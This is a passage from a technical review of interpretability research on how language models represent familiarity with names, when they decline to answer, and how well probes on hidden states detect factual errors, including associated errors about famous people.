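Adding the unknown-name direction to the chat model's hidden states made it decline nearly 100% of questions about unknown names, whatever the type. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly on average. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but with the direction added, it made up an answer.

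They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights. If d is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and W is any matrix whose output the model adds to its hidden states, the replacement is

W_new = W − W dᵀ d.

This subtracts the part of each row that points along d, so no layer can write in that direction. The altered model declined far fewer questions about unknown names. Removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it better than adding it does, because adding a large vector can push a model into states it never reaches by itself.

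The steering vectors in these experiments were large, about twice the length of the hidden state. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At steering strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the effects on refusal were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals.

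The features affect recall as well as refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they favour words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the known-name direction increased their attention to the name, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced it, even for known names.

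The researchers compared these changes in attention with the effects of ten random features. The known-name feature increased attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the next-best unknown-name feature beat nine. The unknown-name feature could therefore cause a recall failure if it became active on a name the model knows. The experiments don't show how often this happens without steering.

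Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict wrong answers to individual questions. They excluded questions that a model declined to answer, and read the hidden states after the question but before the answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model with two billion weights, the best feature separated right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Since the test mixed known and unknown names, and models make far more errors about unknown ones, familiarity alone could explain part of that score.

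### A refusal that is on by default

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from reading a name to refusing to answer. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributed, directly or through other features, to one word of the output.

When the researchers gave the model plain text instead of a conversation, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked for Batkin's sport, it apologised and explained that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The graph for the start of the apology shows these steps:

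1. The mention of a sport activates features that favour the name of a sport as the answer.
2. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. These are therefore on by default, whatever the question.
3. The name activates features for unfamiliar names, which add to the activity of the "can't answer" features.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the features that favour a sport, and the reply begins with an apology.

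The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him. These activate more general features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball".

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the features' activity. When they activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

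A false answer about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, shows how this circuit can fail. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study.

| Question | Known-answer features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
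|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | active | suppressed | basketball (true) |
| Michael Batkin's sport | inactive | active | declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | weakly active | suppressed | a paper by others (false) |
| A paper by Josh Batson | inactive | active | declines |

Karpathy's name activated several of the same known-answer features as Jordan's, although less strongly. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. Without that suppression, the model apparently answered because the name was familiar, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his. A famous paper from his field was then a plausible guess.

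The evidence for this circuit has gaps. Activating the unfamiliar-name features during the Jordan question did not make the model decline. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, which suggests that the researchers found only part of the mechanism. And since each graph covers a single prompt, it can't show how often false answers arise this way.

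The researchers also left open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess about what it is likely to know based on the names in the question. The Karpathy example fits the second reading. A model that recognises a researcher can usually say something true about them, so the guess is usually right, but it was wrong for this request.

### Estimating how much a model knows about a name

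Most names are less familiar to a model than Jordan but more familiar than Batkin. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a probe for such cases, called KEEN. It uses only the model's hidden states for a subject's name to estimate the share of questions about that subject that the model will answer correctly.

They put each name into the neutral phrase "This document describes", followed by the name. They then took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model, rescaled them and averaged them into a vector z. The estimate is

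estimated accuracy = σ(θ · z),

where θ is a set of learned weights and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The subjects were 3,472 names from PopQA, with about five questions each, and the researchers tested the probe on names that they had not used in training. For George Washington, for instance, the right estimate for the model Pythia 12B was 0.67, because that model answered 67% of the questions about him correctly.

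In six models with up to 13 billion weights, the estimates correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while Wikipedia page views correlated with it at only 0.25 to 0.32. The estimates therefore account for between a third and almost half of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the rest is probably noise, since five questions about a person are a rough measure of a model's accuracy.

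The method also worked for longer texts. Probes trained to predict the share of true claims in a model-written biography reached correlations of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. Probes trained only on short questions still reached 0.60 and 0.62 on the biographies, so they must have detected something about the subject that doesn't depend on the type of task.

One version of the probe converts the hidden state into scores for words in the vocabulary and uses only the 50 most informative scores. Words that raised the probe's estimate tended to be meaningful, such as "Players", "Senator" and "athlet", while those that lowered it were often fragments, such as "adow" and "istol". Gottesman and Geva suggest that the hidden states of little-known subjects contain less content. If so, a model needs no separate record of which names are familiar, because the presence or absence of facts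 in the hidden state can serve as the signal.

The KEEN researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN estimate by 0.18. Its accuracy on 256 other subjects fell, but their estimates stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the hidden states still contained facts that the model could no longer recall. In that case, the probe would partly track what the weights have kept, but would not detect a loss of recall. The estimates may also have stayed the same because the other names were still just as familiar.

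### Famous names and unreliable answers

If familiarity is a good guide to reliable answers, models with a clear familiarity signal should get familiar subjects right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this on four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The names were of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that sounded Polish. Brzezinka asked in Polish for a one-sentence answer to who or what each one was, and read the model's internal activity at the last token of the question.

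Besides a probe, the study used measures that need no training. One of them, the inverse participation ratio, reflects how concentrated the activity is in a feed-forward layer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ² and IPR = Σ pᵢ².

The ratio is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and 0.01 if a hundred neurons share it equally. The idea was that recalling something about a name should involve fewer neurons than making something up. The table shows the results for athletes, with AUROCs from each model's best layer.

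| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented: best concentration measure | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous or invented: probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Famous athletes always described correctly, strict grading | 0 of 42 | 2 of 42 | 10 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| Famous athletes always described correctly, lenient grading | 6 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

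The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under strict grading it never described the same famous athlete correctly in all five attempts. Small models typically identified the person correctly and then added a false achievement, such as crediting Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The strict count also includes some answers that a length limit cut short, which is one reason for the lenient grading.

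Taking the best of many layers inflates an AUROC. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random and repeated the search, the best layer reached about 0.70 to 0.74 in the top 5% of shuffles, so the real results were well above chance. But separating famous from invented names is easy, and the AUROC is already near 1.0 in the smallest model. That leaves it little room to rise, so the table isn't evidence that familiarity stops improving with size. The table shows that a model can recognize names almost perfectly and still be very unreliable on facts about them.

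The signal mostly reflects familiarity, though a smaller part may come from how the invented names are spelled. The concentration measures separated famous from obscure athletes, all with real names, just as well, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, even though the models should have known almost nothing about either group.

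Among the 42 famous athletes, it was much harder to predict which ones a model would describe correctly. In the eight comparisons with enough correct and incorrect descriptions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. Brzezinka treats the highest figure, from the 11B model, as only suggestive. Disagreement among a model's five answers predicted errors better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87, but that test was considerably easier because it covered all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, for whom any description is false.

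A probe for familiarity can also pick up the wording of the question. Probes trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost perfectly on the other two groups. But the question about cities began with "what is" instead of "who is", and a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.64 for athletes in the worst case. When the study used the same wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers reached at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98.

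### Learned from text and used by later training

A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), examined how the signal varies with popularity in twelve models from four families, with up to 14 billion weights. It used 1,200 real Polish names, in ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka compared a familiarity probe's ranking of names with their ranking by page views, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

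The correlation was 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models but no more than 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, two multilingual families. Size made little difference in Qwen3, where the correlation was 0.08 with 1.7 billion weights and 0.11 with 14 billion. It was 0.28 to 0.36 in PLLuM, a family whose larger models are Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in the original Mistral model to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the Llama pair. The models in each pair have the same architecture and size, so the additional Polish text is the most likely reason for the increase.

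This fits with other evidence that the signal comes from ordinary next-word training. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained only on the base model's hidden states, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies, with no chatbot training, and it was still less confident about unfamiliar people. Telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps a model predict text, because it can predict specific facts after a familiar name and only common values after an unfamiliar one.

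Whether the signal leads to abstention depends on later training. In the first Polish study, Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones. Only two answers were refusals and one was hedged. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstention, but Gemma 4 12B, given the same questions, declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. In the follow-up, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals, although probes could separate real from invented names in all three.

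The most detailed steering results in a recent model also come from Gemma 4 12B. At layer 30 of 48, Brzezinka subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, then added the resulting direction in varying amounts. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish, and at high strengths they made the output nonsensical.

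A separate direction at layer 44, calculated from the difference between questions the model declined and questions it answered, also lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes, from 73% to 36%, but had no effect for famous ones. The two directions were quite different, which suggests that the model represents familiarity in its middle layers and the decision to decline in later ones. The study doesn't prove that this decision normally depends on the familiarity representation. It tested the familiarity direction on the same athletes used to calculate it, and it applied the direction throughout the answer, not just while the model read the question.

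Gemma's refusals also depended on the type of name. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of the time for cities, even though the cities covered the same popularity bands. Later training had apparently made the model cautious about describing people. A refusal therefore partly reflects the developer's choices about when a model should refuse, and an answer doesn't show that the name was familiar.

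### One value for every question

KEEN processes a name before any question is asked, so in Gottesman and Geva's example, its estimate for Napoleon is the same whether the question is about his birthplace or his military academy. The probe might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't identify the academy as the missing fact. Any probe that reads the hidden state at a name has this limit when the question comes after the name, because attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens.

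A reading at the end of the question could reflect the particular fact being asked about. The Polish studies couldn't test this, because they included only one question about each name. In the Karpathy example, the known-answer features were active although the model couldn't supply a paper, which suggests that general familiarity with the name can still dominate the reading.

A signal that reflects only the name can predict correct answers well or poorly, depending on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the names in a test and 10% of the time on the other half, with the same number of questions about each name. A signal that only separates these two groups has an AUROC of 0.90 for correct answers. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one comes from the better-known group and the wrong one from the other group 81% of the time.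 Both come from the same group 18% of the time, which counts as half. But the signal is the same for every question about a given name, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. To show that a signal tracks individual facts, researchers have to compare right and wrong answers about the same name, or about names that the model knows equally well.

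## Signals that an answer is correct

A signal that an answer is correct has to change with the question or the answer, so it can't depend only on a name. Researchers have trained probes to detect such a signal at the words of the answer, at the end of the question, and by comparing rival answers to the same question. These probes beat chance by a wide margin, but they may be detecting that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true.

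### Probing the words of the answer

When asked for the capital of Connecticut, a chatbot may answer "Hartford" and then describe the city. Only the word "Hartford" determines whether the reply is right, yet earlier probes usually read the last token of the question or of the reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead read the hidden state at the "exact answer" tokens, which are the tokens that determine whether the reply is correct if they are changed. They used a language model to find these tokens in each reply.

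The experiments tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and did not restrict the length of their answers. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The signals in the last two rows come only from the model's output.

| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
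| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lowest score the model gave any token of the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Model's probability of "true" when asked about its answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Probing the right token improved results far more for Mistral than for Llama, where the probe beat the best output score by only 0.04. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the answer.

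The early peak comes before the model has written anything, so it can't reflect whether a particular answer is true. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. Part of that ability is familiarity with the subject, and TriviaQA mixes well-known subjects with obscure ones.

### Predicting recall before the answer

If a model's hidden states show in advance that it will fail to recall a fact, a system could stop it from answering. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) looks for such a signal for individual facts. The researchers gave models unfinished statements about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token.

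A subject's name alone would not be enough for this task, because for 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but failed on at least one other.

The researchers labelled each fact using the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary. A fact was "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and "forgotten" if the reverse. This gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts for Gemma 2 2B. On facts held back for testing, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the baseline. The probe did about as well on Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia, a family of older open models, the AUROC rose from 0.55 at 70 million weights to 0.84 at 1.4 billion, then hardly changed up to 12 billion.

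Predicting these labels is easier than predicting errors, because they leave out many borderline facts and don't require the model to give the right answer. If a model ranks "Honolulu" 20th for Obama's birthplace and answers "Chicago", the fact still counts as known. The probe therefore predicts whether the correct answer has any support in the model, which is closer to whether the fact is stored than to whether the model will answer correctly. The scores also pool all subjects and relations, so they don't show how well the probe separates facts about the same film.

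### Comparing answers to the same question

Familiarity can't help a probe choose between two answers to one question, because the name is the same in both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their measure of knowledge on such comparisons. For a question with a set of right and wrong candidate answers, it is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

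By this measure, a model has perfect knowledge of the answer if K = 1. The scores can come from the model's output or from its hidden states. The researchers call knowledge "hidden" when scores from the hidden states give a higher K than any of the output scores.

The researchers tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a recording's label or a book's author, which are all hard to guess. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from each model and also took its most likely answer. If the correct answer from the dataset was not among these, they added it. Another language model graded the answers.

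The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the question and a candidate answer together. The researchers trained the probe on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, using questions that the model usually answered correctly. The output scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct.

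For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma strongly favoured BMW:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
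| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

The two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs, and K is the fraction of those pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When answers are scored by probability, "Volvo" outscores three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

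The probe gave a higher average K than every output score for all three models and all four relations. It beat the best output score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence that hidden states contain information about individual facts, since neither the fame of the subject nor the difficulty of the question can explain it. But ranking answers well doesn't guarantee that a probe can flag a wrong one. In the Volvo example, the probe gave even the best answer a score below 0.5, and "Volvo" scored barely higher than "BMW Group", so the score of one answer alone might not show whether it was right.

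The practical gain was also small. On average, the models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to select from the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of questions, so this method found a right answer just over half the time when one was available.

Even if hidden states predict correctness better than each output score separately, they may add little to all the scores combined. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the text of the question and answer with the model's probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. When models had to recall cybersecurity codes, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004, but the combined signals were already nearly perfect and left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gain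 was about 0.039.

### How well the probes transfer

If models had a single internal marker of truth, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences that test common sense.

Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the researchers had replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, so a probe that ranked answers backwards also counted as a success. No result could then fall below 0.5, so a value slightly above it means little. The advantage of the transferred probes mostly disappeared when the researchers subtracted the AUROC of the best score based on the model's output.

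Probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions kept some of their advantage on others, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, and no universal one. The lack of a universal signal is less of a problem for stored facts than for a general lie detector.

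Changes to the prompt can also make a probe less accurate. Tamoyan and colleagues tested theirs on altered versions of the same kinds of statements. Accuracy fell from 82% to about 80% when the name was in quotation marks, to 79% when an unrelated sentence came first, and to 76% when the prompt first stated the fact as a question. It fell the most, to 65%, when the prompt included other facts about the same subject, perhaps because they made every subject look familiar. All of these tests used the same relations, so they don't show whether a probe trained on directors and release years would work for composers, for example.

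### Errors that share the machinery of recall

Training and testing on the same mix of questions can hide a more serious weakness. Cheang and colleagues, who compared Obama's supposed birthplace in Chicago with Brenda Johnston's in Portland, argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something. They call a false answer that draws on a learned link to the subject an associated hallucination, and one without such a link an unassociated hallucination. (The shorter terms "associated error" and "unassociated error" mean the same here.)

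According to one account, a model asked where Obama was born can recall "Chicago" through the same steps as the right answer, "Honolulu", because its weights link Obama strongly to both cities.

The researchers sorted real errors by how much the model's next-word probabilities changed when they blocked attention from the name. They measured the change as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the block, which is zero if the two sets are identical. The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers.

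The experiments used 12,293 prompts that asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in Wikidata. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of its errors, and the share was similar for Mistral 7B.

The researchers then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors each time. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

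| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views and probability were useless for associated errors. Agreement between five sampled answers did somewhat better, at 0.62, but this was far below the 0.84 it reached for unassociated errors.

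An AUROC in the 0.6s means many false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, a detector for associated errors caught 60% of them but flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the rates were 87% and 7.5%.

The hidden states suggest why a probe can find unassociated errors more easily than associated ones. In the early layers, the states at the end of the prompt were very similar across questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, information about each subject had reduced the similarity to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. When little information from the subject's name reaches the end of the prompt, the states there still mostly reflect the prompt's wording. Unassociated errors therefore cluster together, while associated errors are scattered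 among the correct answers.

Training a model to abstain ran into the same difficulty. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made errors of one kind, while keeping 1,000 of its correct answers. They then tested it on new questions:

| Training used | Declined, unassociated errors | Declined, associated errors | Declined, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
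| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not given here |

After training on unassociated errors, the model declined questions that led to associated errors no more often than questions it had answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it recalled little about the subject, as with Brenda Johnston. This doesn't prevent errors on questions like Obama's birthplace, where the model recalls a lot about the subject but can still answer wrongly.

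Associated errors are also more common for famous people. In the least visited third of subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most visited third, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. The associated share of mistakes therefore rose from about 1% for obscure people to 29% for famous people, whom users probably also ask about most.

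### Objections to the challenge

One objection is that the result is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so strong attention to the name is expected in those errors. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt. Each had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and a weaker effect on unassociated errors.

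These checks are not fully independent, because information about the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. If blocking attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the name should barely change it either. Measurements outside this path give better support. The vectors at the names were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Page views, which come from outside the model, showed a similar pattern.

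The sorting also guarantees some of the contrast, because it selects the errors that most resemble correct answers in one respect. They could still differ in other respects. If the hidden states also contained a strong, separate signal of truth, a probe could have used it to distinguish these errors from correct answers.

The probes with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 were trained only on associated errors and correct answers, so the mix of training examples was not the problem. The choice of hidden state may explain their weak performance. The best of these probes read the final layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had given its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, in middle to later layers. Gekhman and colleagues also let their probe compare candidates. The Volvo example suggests that ranking "Honolulu" against "Chicago" could be easier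 than judging "Chicago" alone.

The hidden states seem to hold a little information about associated errors that the output lacks. For these errors, the best probe beat the answer's probability by 0.20 in Llama, compared with 0.07 for unassociated errors. Some of that advantage may come from the type of question. If models make associated errors more often about spouses than about birth dates, for instance, a probe could score above chance by recognising which the prompt asks for.

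### Evidence from other models and other kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues studied only two models, each with seven or eight billion weights. A larger model might keep a clearer record of which associations are true. The evidence on this comes from studies that sorted errors differently.

Orgad and colleagues asked four models each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to predict the pattern across those answers from a single reply. The probes recognised questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. These figures measure how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from all the others, not how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They are still consistent with the idea that a stable error looks much like a stable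 correct answer.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, compared repeated and varying errors by asking four models each question three times. They treated an error as repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched. One model said all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Disagreement between answers separated varying errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the range was 0.34 to 0.55.

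That contrast is almost true by definition, as the researchers point out, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other signals. For the two diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it word by word, they used only how a single answer took shape. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all six comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only four. The AUROCs for repeated errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so these errors were partly detectable.

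A model may repeat an answer without having associated it with the person. It may answer "baseball" every time only because of how Noto's name sounds, as with "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested such links between names and attributes using 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on half of the people.

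Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but all of them, including linear probes, became much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Failing to abstain is partly reasonable, though, because if unfamiliar people follow the same rule, a guess based on the surname will be right at least 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9. A model that guesses this way is often right without having stored the fact, and it can be just as confident when it is wrong.

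The same researchers tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the things named in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector, including linear probes, became less accurate as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they could access only through an online service, they measured stated confidence and consistency. Both rose with the overlap, even for wrong answers. The weakness of probes therefore extends beyond the smallest models, but these tests don't show how well a probe would work on a model as strong as GPT-5.

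A model's weights can also keep the right fact alongside a strong wrong association. *HACK* (2025) defines a class of errors that a model makes with high certainty even though its weights have kept the correct answer. In these errors, a competing association overrides the fact. Gemma's answer about the Volvo B58 looks like an error of this kind.

### Detectors that try to separate the cases

If different errors leave different traces, several specialised probes might do better than one general probe. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using twelve models with up to 70 billion weights. They trained a probe to detect wrong answers, then blocked attention from the key words of the question. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it didn't, because the probe then apparently relied on the answer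 itself. In answer-anchored cases, the prediction stayed much the same even when they removed the whole question.

Models were more accurate in the question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve more popular subjects. This fits the idea that probes detect recall. However, blocking the question may make any answer look to the probe as if the model had not recalled it. The probe's output would then change mainly for answers it had first classified as correct, and most of those are correct, so the link with accuracy could partly follow from how question-anchored cases are defined.

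A second probe could distinguish the two cases from the hidden states alone, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. Luo and colleagues used it to combine two specialised error detectors. On PopQA, this raised the AUROC for Llama 3 8B from 0.89 to 0.92. Adjusting how strongly the answer attended to the question raised it to 0.94. On a set of questions people typed into Google, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75 with the combined detectors and to 0.79 with the adjustment.

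It isn't clear which errors account for these gains. An associated error depends on the name, so the probe's output for it would probably be question-anchored, as it would be for most recalled facts. The two categories describe where the probe gets its information, so they don't separate true recalled answers from false ones.

Sparse autoencoders offer another route, since a general probe may blur together features that mark particular mistakes. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used 131,072 such features in Gemma 2 9B. They first found the layers in which the features of false answers moved sharply away from the average for true ones, which were layers 23 to 35 of 42. Within these layers, they scored each feature by how much it raised the wrong word relative to the right one:

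score = feature's activity × (its push towards the wrong word − its push towards the right word).

A linear probe trained on the 100 features with the highest average scores had an AUROC of 0.93 on new examples from HaluEval, the dataset used for training, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The best rival detector scored 0.84 and 0.79, so the probe's advantage shrank from 0.09 on HaluEval to 0.01 on TriviaQA.

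Some of the features look relevant to associated errors. One was most active when the model confused people from the same field, such as Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Another was active when it replaced Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates. These mistakes plausibly come from strong links between the names. But Chen and colleagues chose which features to display partly because the features' strongest examples were all errors, so these examples don't show how many such errors the features miss. They also didn't report separate scores for associated and unassociated errors, so an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA could come almost entirely from detecting the unassociated ones.

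### Which reconstructed answers leave a trace

The answers easiest to detect from a model's internal state are those it generates with almost nothing stored about the subject. In these cases, little information moves from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, the hidden states stay close to the general pattern for that kind of question, and the probabilities spread over many answers. Probes, confidence measures and repeated sampling can all detect this.

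The signs of error are much weaker when an answer comes from a strong but wrong association. Information still travels from the name, the probabilities concentrate on a few answers, and the model may repeat the same one each time. The false paper that Claude attributed to Andrej Karpathy fits some of this pattern, since it came from his field and his name activated the features for a known answer. The best evidence that the truth may still be readable comes from comparing rival answers, but a user who receives a single false answer has nothing to compare it with.

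A detector's average score doesn't show how well it catches these errors unless researchers also report what share of the test they make up. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share. With scores of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones, the overall AUROC would be 0.89 for all of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data and 0.86 for its errors about the most visited subjects. These figures are optimistic because they assume a separate probe for each kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained one probe on both kinds, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

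The mix of errors may also change as models improve. A model that has stored something about nearly every subject in a test will make few errors of the Portland kind, so a larger share of its errors may be of the Chicago kind. Its accuracy would rise, but the mistakes it still made would be harder to detect from its hidden states.

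## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outside observer does

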